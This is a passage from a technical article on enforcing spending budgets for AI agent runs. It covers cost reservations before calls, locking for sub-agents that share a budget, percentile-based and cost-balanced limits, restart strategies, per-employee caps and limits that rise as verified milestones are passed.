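Suppose a run has a limit of $1.00 and has spent $0.96, and its next call will cost $0.12. Software that checks spending only after each call allows this one, because $0.96 is below the limit, and stops the run at $1.08. If the software instead adds the $0.12 to the total before the call, it blocks the call because the total would exceed $1.00, and the run ends at $0.96.

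When a single agent makes one call at a time, checking the budget after each call lets the run exceed its limit by at most the cost of the last call. Many operators can accept that if their calls cost a few cents. But a call that reads 800,000 tokens costs $8 without caching, so a run with a $1.00 limit could end near $9. The overshoot can be larger if a call starts a sub-agent, because the sub-agent's whole run may finish before the next check.

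Some systems show the model how much of its budget remains. *Thinking Before Thinking* describes prompts that update the model each time it has used another tenth of its budget and instruct it to finish when the budget is nearly gone. If the model continues, the system submits the latest worker's output as the answer.

The message is a soft limit, so the software must also enforce a hard one. Ye and Tan cite research in which models often exceeded a tight token budget stated in the prompt. The message is still useful because it gives the agent a chance to answer before the software cuts it off.

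### Reserving the cost in advance

Checking before a call requires a cost that nobody knows yet, because the model hasn't written its reply. The software can instead set aside the most the call could cost and correct the amount afterwards. This is called a reservation, and it works as follows:

1. The software estimates the largest number of input tokens the provider could bill for and sets a maximum length for the reply. It multiplies each by its price and adds the results to get the reservation.
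2. It adds the reservation to the money already spent and to any other reservations still open. If the total exceeds the limit, it refuses the call. Otherwise it records the reservation.
3. It sends the call, including the maximum reply length, which the provider enforces.
4. When the reply arrives, it replaces the reservation with the real cost, calculated from the token counts that the provider reports.

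Suppose a run with a $1.00 limit has spent $0.80. The next call can use at most 8,000 input tokens ($0.08) and 2,000 output tokens ($0.10), so the software reserves $0.18. The total of $0.98 is within the limit, so the call goes ahead. It uses 5,000 input tokens and 600 output tokens, which cost $0.08, so the software records $0.88 as spent and releases the other $0.10 of the reservation.

To see why this works, let B be the limit, S the money spent and H the sum of the open reservations. Step 2 guarantees that S + H ≤ B whenever a call starts. Step 4 removes a reservation r from H and adds the actual cost c to S. As long as c is no more than r, S + H can't rise, so S never exceeds B.

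The proof depends on c ≤ r. According to Khan, this holds only if the input estimate is not too low, the provider respects the maximum reply length, the reported usage is correct, and prices stay the same during the run.

Continuing the example, another call with a reservation of $0.18 would bring the total to $1.06, so the software refuses it, even though a call like the last one would fit. The software could instead limit the reply to 800 output tokens, which the $0.04 left after paying $0.08 for the input would cover. Sikaroudi's library does something similar by capping each reply at the number of tokens left in the budget. That cap doesn't restrict the input, which needs its own check, and a reply that reaches the cap may break off in the middle of a sentence or a tool call.

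### How the methods compared in tests

Khan compared six ways of enforcing a $0.02 limit on the retrying agent, with 30 runs each. Five exceeded the limit in every run: the step caps of LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen; a small piece of code that adds up the cost after every model call; and LiteLLM, a gateway with its own budgets. The sixth, Khan's own library, reserves the cost in advance and did not exceed the limit in any run.

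Khan set the model's temperature to 0, so the 30 runs of each method were almost identical and provide little more evidence than a single run. A separate test of the library, with 160 runs on two models at four temperatures, provides better evidence. No run exceeded its limit, and the library never rejected a call that it should have allowed.

The gateway exceeded the limit because it could count the cost of each call only after the provider had done the work. It let through the call that crossed the limit and blocked the next one. With a limit of $0.0054 on Claude Haiku 4.5, both the gateway and the code that added up costs allowed spending of $0.0091 per run, or 168% of the limit.

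A simplified Python version of the reservation method also spent $0.0091 in that test. It checked before each call, but its rough estimate of the input was too low, so it approved a call that broke the limit. Checking in advance helped only once the estimate was high enough.

The full library spent nothing on Claude Haiku 4.5 at the same limit, because its reservation for the first call was larger than the whole budget. It stopped after spending 12% of the limit on GPT-4o mini and 34% on Llama 3.3 70B. These results are perfect if judged only by overshoot, but the agents got little or no work done.

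For a single agent, the method needs very little code. A four-line Python counter with the same estimates also stayed within budget in all 30 runs. In another comparison, with a $0.02 limit, Khan's library, a properly locked counter, and Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts each allowed one call and refused the second. These limits are far smaller than most operators would set, and the tests covered only agents stuck in retry loops. But the arithmetic is the same for larger amounts, so the main uncertainty is whether the estimates stay high enough in other kinds of work.

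### What certainty costs

A reservation has to cover the worst case, so it usually exceeds the real cost. The table shows Khan's figures for three ways of estimating it.

| Estimate | Reservation compared with real cost | Added delay per call |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the request in bytes, with a safety margin | 4 to 6 times | Almost none |
| Adaptive version of the byte estimate | About 2.1 times (median) | Almost none |
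| Exact token count | 1.0 to 1.1 times | 0.9 to 1.7 seconds |

The byte estimate assumes that a text never has more tokens than bytes. It is quick but usually too high, since an English token usually takes up several bytes. For Anthropic's models, Khan doubles the estimate, because complicated tool descriptions led to bills up to 1.88 times the undoubled estimate. Across 5,190 calls, the default method reserved 6.2 times the real cost on average but only 2.5 times at the median, so a minority of very large reservations raised the average.

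An exact count would add 1.5 to 3 minutes to a run of 100 calls. This delay is minor if each call already takes half a minute, but it is a serious problem for an agent that has to answer a customer quickly.

A reservation sets money aside without spending it. If the provider bills for use at the end of the month, a large reservation costs the operator nothing once the software has released it. On a prepaid account, the operator has to keep the reserved money available. Khan gives the example of 1,000 runs a day averaging $0.50 each, which would spend $500 a day but reserve $3,000.

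Large reservations also end runs early. Khan connected the library to Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, and gave it 40 tasks and a $0.05 limit. It completed 22 tasks and refused 18, spending $0.0404 and leaving almost a fifth of the budget unused. An operator can reduce this waste without delaying most calls by switching to exact counts only when the budget is nearly gone.

Prompt caching widens the gap. The hundredth call in the earlier pricing example reads 101,000 tokens and costs about $0.11 if all but the newest 1,000 come from the cache. If the cache misses, storing the whole prompt again costs 1.25 times the normal rate, or $1.26. A strict reservation has to cover that amount, which is about 11 times the likely cost. An operator who reserves only the cached price will refuse fewer calls but may exceed the budget after a miss.

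### Costs the software cannot see

Some models write out hidden reasoning before they reply, and the provider charges for it. According to Khan, this reasoning can take 5 to 50 times as many tokens as the visible reply, and the maximum reply length doesn't always limit it. The amount reserved can therefore be far too low. If the software reserves $0.10 for 2,000 output tokens and the model also uses 20,000 hidden ones, the output costs up to $1.10.

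Only the provider can stop this while the model is still writing. Some providers let the caller choose a reasoning effort level or cap the number of reasoning tokens. A cap is more useful for a budget because the software can add it to the reservation. In one setup Khan examined, the cap was 1,024 tokens at $15 per million, which adds about $0.015 to each call. An effort level doesn't set a limit, so the operator has to measure typical use and add a margin. Khan found that early estimates were sometimes wrong by a factor of ten.

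Operators should check whether the provider counts hidden tokens towards the maximum reply length on the model they use. If it does, the ordinary reservation already covers those tokens.

Missing or incorrect usage figures cause a related problem. Khan found four public reports of them, all from users of one framework. If an agent cancels a reply partway through, for instance, the final token count may never arrive. The budget software then records too little spending and allows calls that it should refuse.

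To see how much this matters, Khan simulated providers that report only a fraction of the real cost, with 1,000 runs for each case.

| Share of the real cost reported | Runs over the limit | Average overshoot |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0 of 1,000 | 0% |
| A half | 666 of 1,000 | 14% |
| A fifth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 138% |
| A tenth | 1,000 of 1,000 | 354% |

Checking the provider's actual bill can reduce overshoot. In the simulation where the provider reported a fifth of the cost, correcting the total after every three calls reduced the average overshoot to 23%. How well this works depends on how quickly the provider updates its billing records. If an update takes an hour, the software can't correct the total during a ten-minute run.

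Providers also offer spending limits, which an agent's code can't bypass. OpenAI's limits apply to a whole organisation and Anthropic's to a workspace, which can contain many agents. These limits can't divide a budget between runs or add up spending across providers. Khan recommends using them as an overall limit and setting a smaller budget for each run within it.

### When several agents share a budget

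If five sub-agents share a budget with $0.10 left, each might check the balance, find $0.10, and start a call that costs $0.08. Together they would spend $0.40, which is $0.30 more than the budget allows. To prevent this, the software has to check the balance and deduct the cost of the call in a single operation, so that no other agent can read the balance in between. Programmers usually do this with a lock, which lets only one agent use the balance at a time. An agent needs to hold the lock only during the check and deduction, so the model calls can still run at the same time.

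Khan tested this with three sub-agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. The amounts in the table are in thousandths of a cent. Each call cost 23, and the methods that reserved money before a call set aside 31 for it.

| Method | Budget | Sub-agents allowed to work | Spent | Runs over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
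| Separate shares | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 100 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The unsafe version overshoots only if the budget is below 69, so a developer who tests it with a larger budget won't find the mistake.

With a budget of 60, the lock allowed one sub-agent to work, while equal shares of 20 were too small for any sub-agent to start. If the locked version had made the others wait, it could have allowed another call, because the first settled at 23 and left 37, enough for another reservation of 31. Waiting makes fuller use of the budget but slows down agents meant to work in parallel.

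Khan's library used budget shares and relied on Rust to keep them separate. In Rust, a value can have only one owner, and the compiler rejects a program that uses the value after giving it away. Khan applied this rule to budgets, so a program that copies a share or spends it twice won't compile. The compiler rejected all three versions of the unsafe code that Khan wrote in Rust.

A correctly written lock gives the same protection, and it also never overshot in 30 runs when Khan tried it in Rust. The ownership rule's advantage is that developers can't forget to apply it. Few developers can use it now, because none of the 21 projects in Khan's catalogue is written in Rust. Khan's Python version can check for such mistakes only while the program is running.

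Sikaroudi's library also gives each sub-agent a share and subtracts it from the parent's budget. An early version accepted negative amounts, so a parent with 100 tokens could give a sub-agent −50 and end up with 150. The library now rejects negative amounts, and a sub-agent can't have unlimited use of any resource that is limited for its parent.

Ye and Tan state the general rule as a conservation law, meaning that the budgets a parent agent hands out can't add up to more than its own. They report no violations in their delegation tests.

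### Charging every level above

Separate shares can leave part of a budget unused, because a sub-agent that finishes early may hold an allowance that another one needs. Agent libOS instead counts each use of a resource against the agent that caused it, the agent that started it, and every agent above them. Suppose a main agent has a limit of 100 calls and starts five sub-agents with a limit of 30 each. The sub-agents' limits add up to 150, but each of their calls also counts towards the main agent's 100, so the whole group stops at 100. A sub-agent that needs only 5 calls leaves the rest for the others.

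When agents share a budget, a fast one can use up what the others need. Khan saw this when four sub-agents drew on a single $0.05 budget in Rig. They stayed within the limit, but one made 11 calls and another only 2. Individual limits, like the 30 calls in the example, keep one agent from taking everything.

Agent libOS applies this method to model calls, tool calls, bytes read and written, running time, processor time and peak memory. It doesn't track spending or the provider's bill, so an operator still needs a separate spending limit.

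It can also check a budget in two ways. A quick check rejects work that clearly won't fit but doesn't set any of the budget aside, so two agents can both pass it and together exceed the limit. A reservation sets the amount aside and records it in permanent storage before the work starts, so the record survives a crash.

### Calls with an unknown outcome

A program can crash, or lose its connection, after it sends a call and before it gets an answer. The provider may have done the work and charged for it, or may never have received the request. Releasing the reservation would be unsafe in the first case. Agent libOS decides according to what its records can prove:

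- If the call definitely never started, the runtime releases the reservation.
- If the call finished, the runtime charges what it measured.
- If the call may have started and no better measurement exists, the runtime charges the full reservation and marks the outcome as unknown.

The runtime never automatically repeats a call with an unknown outcome, since a second attempt could double the cost or send a payment twice. Some providers keep a record that the runtime can check to learn what happened and correct the outcome. Zhang tested six situations in which the program crashed at different points, and the restarted program sent no duplicate requests in any of them. These were scripted tests by the system's developer, with a simulated provider.

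Charging the full amount enforces the limit but can use up a budget on work that never happened. If a run has $1.00 and reserves $0.18 per call, five lost connections would use $0.90 of it, even if the provider charged nothing. An operator with an unreliable connection may therefore see runs stop early for reasons unrelated to the agent.

All of these methods depend on one reliable record of the budget. Khan's library keeps that record in a single program, so if a company runs copies of an agent on several machines, each copy enforces the full limit separately. Ten copies with a $1.00 budget could spend $10 in total. The company needs a central service that grants reservations to every machine. Khan outlines one that lends each machine part of the budget for a limited time, but has not evaluated it in use. A lost connection is again the difficult case, because the service can't determine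 whether a disconnected machine has already spent its share.

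## How ordinary runs vary, and where to set a limit

Budget software enforces the spending limit the operator sets. A limit that is too low stops agents that are doing useful work, while one that is too high lets a runaway run waste more money. To choose well, the operator needs to know how much runs cost when the agent is working properly, including long runs. Recent measurements show that these costs vary a great deal, even between attempts at the same task.

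### How much honest runs differ

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, recorded about 16,000 runs of one coding agent. The agent attempted 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bug reports with tests, four times each with each of eight models. On average, the problem that used the most tokens took about 7 million more than the one that used the fewest.

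When a model attempted the same problem four times, the run that used the most tokens typically used about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. The largest ratio was 30.

Token use also varied between models. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used, on average, over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. The gap remained on the 230 problems that all eight models solved, so it wasn't only because some models struggled with harder problems. These models are all old now, but newer ones could differ in the same way, and a token limit that suits one model may stop another's ordinary work.

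*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (Smékal, 2026), a single-author preprint, looks more closely at repeated runs, using 2,700 runs of one model, Kimi K3, on five problems from the same set. Smékal wrote 12 descriptions of each problem and ran the model on each description 15 times at each of three levels of reasoning effort.

With the description and effort fixed, the spread was a factor of 1.34, so about two thirds of runs cost between 0.75 and 1.34 times the typical amount. Among four runs with that spread, the most expensive would usually cost about 1.8 times as much as the cheapest, close to the ratio Bai and colleagues found.

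The settings made a larger difference. Raising the effort from low to maximum increased the average cost from $0.12 to $0.56. Replacing a detailed description with a short user story raised the average cost by 30% overall and by 115% on one problem. None of the descriptions made repeated runs noticeably more consistent.

More expensive runs were not reliably more successful. Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs on each problem by cost and found that success rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files more often. Models also tended to use more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on those they all solved. The difference was under 0.5 million tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2.

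METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has tried much larger budgets. It let six models spend up to $10,000 per run on speeding up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real gains of about 1% and 1.5%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 achieved none.

METR estimated that human experts had paid about $2,500 for each 1% gain, though it considers this figure very uncertain. By that estimate, people became better value than the models above a budget of between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. An operator may have good reason to stop even an ordinary run once someone else could finish the work for less.

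### Estimating the cost of a new task

People's estimates of a task's difficulty are a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use on it. Experts had estimated how long each SWE-bench problem would take a developer. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour, while 11.1% of those rated at over an hour used fewer tokens than the average problem rated at under 15 minutes.

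Asking the agent is not much better. When each model inspected a problem and predicted its own token use, the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39, and every model's estimates were too low. The prediction itself cost more than twice as much as the task for two older Claude models, but less than 6% as much for GPT-5.2.

A trial run improves the cost estimate for a new problem. Smékal ran a new problem once at low effort, for about $0.11, and used the result to predict its average cost under the other descriptions and effort levels. The typical error was 36%, compared with 161% for a prediction based only on other problems. Multiplying the prediction by 1.9 covered the average cost in 90% of the settings. Using ten trial runs reduced that factor only to 1.7.

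A limit also has to allow for individual runs that cost more than the average. With Smékal's spread of 1.34, about 99% of runs should cost less than twice the typical amount. Combining the two allowances gives a limit of about 3.8 times the prediction. This is only a starting point, because the model solved four of the five problems at least 98% of the time, and costs may vary much more on hard tasks.

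### Setting a limit by percentile

An operator with records of past runs can choose a limit that only a small share of ordinary runs would exceed. Resource use per run often has a long upper tail, which a log-normal distribution can represent. In this distribution, the logarithm of resource use follows a bell curve.

Suppose the median cost is $1 and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 1. About two thirds of honest runs then cost between $0.37 and $2.72. A limit of $3, three times the median, may seem generous, but it would stop 13.6% of honest runs. The general formula is

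b = m · exp(s · z)

where b is the limit, m the median, s the standard deviation of the logarithm, and z the bell-curve value for the chosen percentile. For the 99th percentile, z is 2.326.

| Limit | Share of honest runs it stops |
|---|---|
| $3.00 | 13.6% |
| $5.18 | 5% |
| $10.24 | 1% |
| $21.98 | 0.1% |

A standard deviation of 1 is plausible for a mixture of tasks. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code works between a user's message and its next stop. The median was about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile in January 2026 was over 45 minutes. A log-normal distribution with those two values has a standard deviation of about 1.3. If costs varied as much as these times, the 99th percentile in the example would double to about $20.60.

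The formula can underestimate rare runs that use far more resources than usual. If repeated runs followed a log-normal distribution with a spread of 1.34, a 30-fold difference between two of them would be practically impossible, yet Bai and colleagues observed one. Percentiles calculated directly from recorded runs avoid this problem but need plenty of data. With 100 runs, only one is above the 99th percentile, so a single odd run can change the limit considerably.

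Old limits can also distort the records. Suppose an operator sets the limit at $10.24, discards the runs stopped by that limit, and later calculates a new 99th percentile from the rest. The new limit would be $7.81, and repeating the process would lower it to $6.59, even though the work hadn't changed. The operator should keep stopped runs in the data, recorded as costing at least the limit, and let a sample of them finish under supervision. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff make a similar check after each set of test runs to see whether the model had enough tokens.

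### Balancing wasted money against lost work

A percentile shows how many honest runs a limit would stop, but not how many it should stop. That depends on how common runaway runs are and how much a lost result matters. Let

- q be the share of runs that run away,
- c the price of one unit of the resource,
- V the net loss from stopping an honest run, which is the value of its result minus what finishing would have cost,
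- f(b) the density of honest runs at the limit b, meaning the share of them that would finish within the next unit of spending.

Consider raising the limit by one small unit. Every runaway run uses the extra unit, which costs q·c per run on average. The change also saves the honest runs that needed just that much more, a gain of (1 − q)·f(b)·V. Raising the limit is worthwhile as long as the gain exceeds the cost, so at the best limit the two are equal:

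(1 − q) · f(b) · V = q · c

This applies only in the upper tail, where runs become rarer as resource use rises. The equation can also hold at a very low limit, but that is the worst choice, because raising the limit from there lets more and more ordinary runs finish.

In the log-normal example, suppose 1% of runs are runaways and stopping an ordinary run loses $20. Resources are measured in dollars, so c is 1. The rule gives a limit of about $16. The table compares this limit with others over 10,000 runs, 100 of which are runaways.

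| Limit | Honest runs it stops | Loss from those runs | Spending by runaway runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1,346 | $26,920 | $300 | $27,220 |
| $8 | 186 | $3,720 | $800 | $4,520 |
| $10.24 | 99 | $1,980 | $1,024 | $3,004 |
| $16 | 28 | $560 | $1,600 | $2,160 |
| $32 | 3 | $60 | $3,200 | $3,260 |

The $3 limit nearly eliminates runaway spending but costs over 12 times as much overall as the $16 limit. Setting the limit at half its best value also does more harm than setting it at twice that value.

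The rule assumes that runaway runs never finish, always spend up to the limit, and do no harm beyond the money they spend. If a runaway agent also sends messages or changes data, c must include the cost of that damage. The rule also treats V as the same for every ordinary run, although stopping a run that was far from finished saves some money. If every result is instead worth $20 before subtracting the cost of finishing the run, the best limit falls to about $15.

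Operators rarely know q, and they can't estimate it from Khan's catalogue of overruns. They could review a sample of runs, but finding no runaways in 300 runs would only show, with 95% confidence, that q is below about 1%. But the best limit changes much less than q or V does.

| Share of runaway runs | Best limit if V is $20 | If V is $100 | If V is $500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $29 | $41 | $57 |
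| 1% | $16 | $24 | $35 |
| 10% | $8 | $13 | $20 |

A tenfold error in q changes the limit by a factor of about two at most, and a fivefold error in V changes it by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. Rough guesses are good enough to rule out a limit of $3 or $300. The limit changes so little because honest runs quickly become rare in the upper tail of this distribution. With a fatter tail, it would be more sensitive to errors in q and V.

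An operator who can't estimate V can start with a limit and use the rule to find the V that would justify it. If 1% of runs are runaways, the 99th-percentile limit of $10.24 is the best choice only when stopping an ordinary run loses about $4 after subtracting the cost of finishing it, or about $8 before. If the result would save an employee an afternoon's work, that limit is too low.

If q is also unknown, the earlier comparison favours setting the limit somewhat too high, but no higher than the owner can afford to lose. The rule needs that ceiling because it works with averages. As q approaches zero, the rule raises the limit without bound, but a single runaway run could still spend the full amount. Attackers can also raise q by starting expensive runs, so past records are weak evidence of its future value.

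### When to restart instead of continuing

When a run has cost far more than usual, the operator can either let it continue or restart the task. The money already spent is gone either way, so the decision depends on how much more each option is likely to cost.

Suppose half the attempts at a task cost $1 and the other half cost $10. An attempt that hasn't finished after $1 needs another $9, while starting again and stopping each new attempt at $1 costs $2 on average, because it takes an average of two attempts to get a short one. Letting every attempt finish would cost $5.50 on average.

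Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) worked out the general theory in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*. A Las Vegas algorithm always gives a correct answer but takes a random amount of time. If the distribution of times is known, the best plan is to stop every attempt at the same cutoff b, chosen to minimise

(average spending per attempt, stopping at b) / (chance that an attempt finishes by b)

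In the example, a cutoff of $1 gives $1 divided by 0.5, or $2.

If the distribution is unknown, they recommend attempts with limits in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4. The whole sequence then repeats, followed by a limit of 8, and so on. Most attempts are short, but longer ones keep appearing in case the task needs them. The expected running time exceeds that of the best plan by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the best plan's running time. They also proved that no strategy that lacks knowledge of the distribution can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor.

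Ordinary variation between repeated runs doesn't justify restarting. With Smékal's spread of 1.34 and a median of $1, letting every run finish costs about $1.04 on average, while restarting any run that reaches $1 costs about $1.80. Restarting saves money when some attempts get stuck and take far longer than the rest, as in the 30-fold case.

The theory also requires attempts to be independent, so that a slow attempt doesn't help predict how long the next will take. An agent's attempts often aren't independent, because the difficulty lies in the task. METR looked at tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. A GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Restarting could help with the mixed group, but each new attempt at a task the agent always failed would waste more money. An operator therefore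 needs to limit the total spent across all attempts.

Attempts can also fail together because they use the same broken tool or misleading instructions, or because a new attempt inherits notes and half-edited files from the last one. Starting from a clean copy of the files removes the inherited notes and edits, but doesn't fix the tool or the instructions.

Restarting also requires actions that are safe to repeat. An agent can rerun a set of tests without harm, but one that sent an invoice in its first attempt may send it again in the second. Unlike a Las Vegas algorithm, an agent can also finish with a wrong answer, so without a reliable test of the result, short limits could favour attempts that give up early.

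### How a good limit goes out of date

As models improve, people give them longer tasks, so a limit based on last year's runs can stop good work this year. METR tracks part of this change with the 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart later showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

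*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later. METR stresses that a time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent runs, and that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

Suppose an agent finishes a task in a quarter of the time a human needs. A task at GPT-5's horizon would take 45 minutes, so a one-hour limit would be enough. A task at Opus 4.6's horizon would take three hours, and the same limit would stop the agent a third of the way through.

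However, the horizon estimate is too uncertain to determine the new limit. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which corresponds to 75 minutes to 16.5 hours in this example. Even the lowest value exceeds the one-hour limit, so the operator can tell that the limit is out of date but not what should replace it. In May 2026, METR also warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

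The result also depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. In one test, METR staff judged that none of the evaluations designed by models were useful.

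Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons greatly overstate what agents do in real work. From figures published by OpenAI and Google, he estimates that OpenAI's internal agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of up to about 9 minutes. He adjusted the OpenAI estimate upward to account for unclear tasks and faulty tools. If he is right, an operator who raised every limit in line with METR's chart would mostly be letting runaway runs use more resources.

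In Claude Code's records, too, the typical run seems to change more slowly than the longest ones. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of working time per turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, while the median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. The longest times then fell somewhat, which Anthropic thinks may be due to new users and a return to office work after the holidays. A 25-minute limit would have stopped fewer than one turn in 1,000 in October but more than one in 1,000 in January, and checking the median would not have revealed the change.

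The mix of work can shift as well. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. By April, a limit based on October's mix would have given too much weight to sessions spent fixing broken code.

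Operators should recalculate limits from their own recent runs whenever they change the model, the effort setting or the kind of work, just as they would retrain a statistical monitor. If the share of legitimate runs that hit the limit rises between those changes, the limit needs revising.

### Limits for tasks and caps for people

Many companies cap AI spending per employee instead of per run. In October 2026, Apple lowered the daily cap for some engineers from $300 to $200, according to unnamed sources cited in Gurman's November article *Apple lowers internal AI usage budgets in move to reduce spending*. The sources said Apple might lower the cap to $100 for some engineers and $25 for some other staff, and that employees could ask senior managers for exemptions. Apple declined to comment.

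Caps at other companies vary. Gurman reports a limit of $200 a week at Tesla. Uber introduced a $1,500 monthly limit after using up its annual AI budget in four months, according to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*.

A cap per person is easy to explain and limits the company's total spending. With a daily cap of $200, 1,000 engineers can spend at most $200,000 a day. The cap also encourages people to consider whether a job needs AI. At the marketing agency Roast, a cap led some staff to stop using AI for repetitive tasks that ordinary software could handle better, according to Digiday's *The case for and against AI token capping*.

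The savings from a lower cap depend on how much people were already spending. eWeek's *Apple Reportedly Cuts Engineers’ AI Spending Cap by 33%* (2026) points out that when the cap falls from $300 to $200 a day, the company saves nothing on an engineer who spends $150. One who spends $250 would have to cut $50 or get an exemption. Some Apple employees told Bloomberg that few of their colleagues used the full $300, so the savings may be small.

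A flat cap may also most restrict the people who use agents well. Anthropic found that Claude Code took about five actions per prompt from a novice and about 12 per prompt from an expert in the subject. Expert sessions were more than twice as likely to end in a success that Anthropic could verify. More actions don't always mean higher costs, but someone who gives an agent long, well-planned jobs is likely to reach a daily cap sooner.

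Some companies therefore combine a cap with human review. Digiday reports that the media agency PMG limits staff to $50 a day and may give those who reach the cap more than once a larger budget or advice on choosing a model. At Brainlabs, another agency, staff who use up their allowance show their work to a department head, who can move them to a higher tier. IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills* describes how the software company Domino Data Lab sets each person's budget by the value it expects them to add and lets them approve their own increases. Self-approval makes this a soft limit, which would do little to stop a run that goes wrong overnight.

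Setting limits by type of task addresses that problem more directly. Ramp, which makes expense-management software, forbids the use of frontier models for some recurring overnight jobs, such as preparing a daily news briefing. For other jobs, an operator could group runs by past cost, model and effort setting, then calculate a limit for each group. The groups should be based on measured costs because human ratings of difficulty predict token use poorly.

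Suppose an engineer's agents do quick fixes with a median cost of $1 and large code migrations with a median cost of $20, both with the spread from the earlier example. A flat limit of $20 per run would stop half the migrations but let a runaway quick fix spend 20 times the median. Separate 99th-percentile limits would be $10.24 for the fixes and about $205 for the migrations. About one migration in 94 would exceed a $200 daily cap on its own, so the engineer would occasionally need an exemption.

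With only the daily cap, a quick fix that gets stuck in the morning could use the whole $200 and leave the engineer without an agent for the rest of the day. Adding the $10.24 limit on quick fixes would stop that run and leave $189.76 for other work.

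## Limits that rise with verified progress

Even with a separate limit for each type of task, an agent that gets stuck early in a large code migration could spend the full $205, because the limit must allow for the longest legitimate migrations. A limit that rises with progress can reduce this loss. The run starts with a small budget, and software releases more each time the run passes a progress check, up to a fixed ceiling.

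### How the budget grows

Before the run, the operator lists the milestones in order, then chooses a starting limit and a higher limit for each milestone. The limit after the last milestone is the ceiling. The software then does the following:

1. Before each model call, it checks whether the call's reservation fits within the current limit. If it doesn't, the run stops.
2. After each step, it runs the check for the next milestone.
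3. If the check passes, it records the milestone and raises the limit to the next amount. Each milestone counts only once, so an agent can't earn more money by breaking and repairing the same code.

Suppose an agent has to fix a reported bug, and the operator sets three milestones. The last column follows a healthy run.

| Point in the run | Limit from then on | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $2 | $0 |
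| A new test reproduces the bug | $4 | $1.40 |
| The new test passes | $7 | $3.60 |
| All the project's tests pass | $8 | $6.10 |

The agent writes a summary and finishes at $6.50. A run that never reproduces the bug stops at $2, and one that reproduces the bug but can't fix it stops at $4. Under a fixed $8 limit, each would spend $8. If half of stuck runs stall before the first milestone, 30% before the second and 20% before the third, a stuck run loses $3.60 on average.

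The disadvantage is that a rising limit can stop a run for spending too much at one stage. An agent that needs $2.50 to reproduce the bug and $5 for the whole job would finish under a fixed $8 limit, but the rising limit stops it at $2. This risk grows with each milestone. If a task has ten stages and each limit stops 1% of the healthy runs that reach it, about 10% of healthy runs won't finish. Because the limits in the example apply to total spending, money left over from a cheap stage remains available later, which helps a little. An operator can set each limit the same way as a limit for a whole run, by weighing wasted money against lost work, using records of what past runs had spent by each milestone.

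### Trials on long workflows

Zhang and colleagues turned to rising limits after fixed ones interrupted legitimate work. One of their controls allowed at most five consecutive steps with tool calls. They tested it on 20 task designs that needed 8 to 12 steps, running each three times, and it interrupted all 60 runs at step 6.

They then made the depth cap depend on how fast the context was growing, and it no longer interrupted any of the 60 workflows. A separate $0.10 spending cap still stopped seven, typically around step 13. The researchers had used these same workflows to design the new rule, so this isn't an independent test. The revised system also stopped all 41 recorded attacks, but other controls acted first every time, so these results don't show whether the new depth rule could stop an attack on its own.

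The researchers tested a spending limit that started at $0.10 and rose to $0.13 when the agent had passed seven of ten milestones, then to $0.16 when it had passed all ten. They compared this with a fixed $0.10 limit on 24 new workflows, running each workflow once under each policy. They used Mistral Small 4 and switched off the other controls. A run succeeded only if it passed every milestone and its answer exactly matched the expected one.

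| Result | Fixed limit | Rising limit |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped early by the budget | 9 | 0 |
| Tool failures | 2 | 2 |
| Mean cost per run | $0.099 | $0.113 |
| Total cost per success | $0.18 | $0.12 |

The rising limit cost more per run but much less per success, because the fixed limit often stopped runs that had already used most of the resources they needed to finish the task.

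### Extra money or the progress condition?

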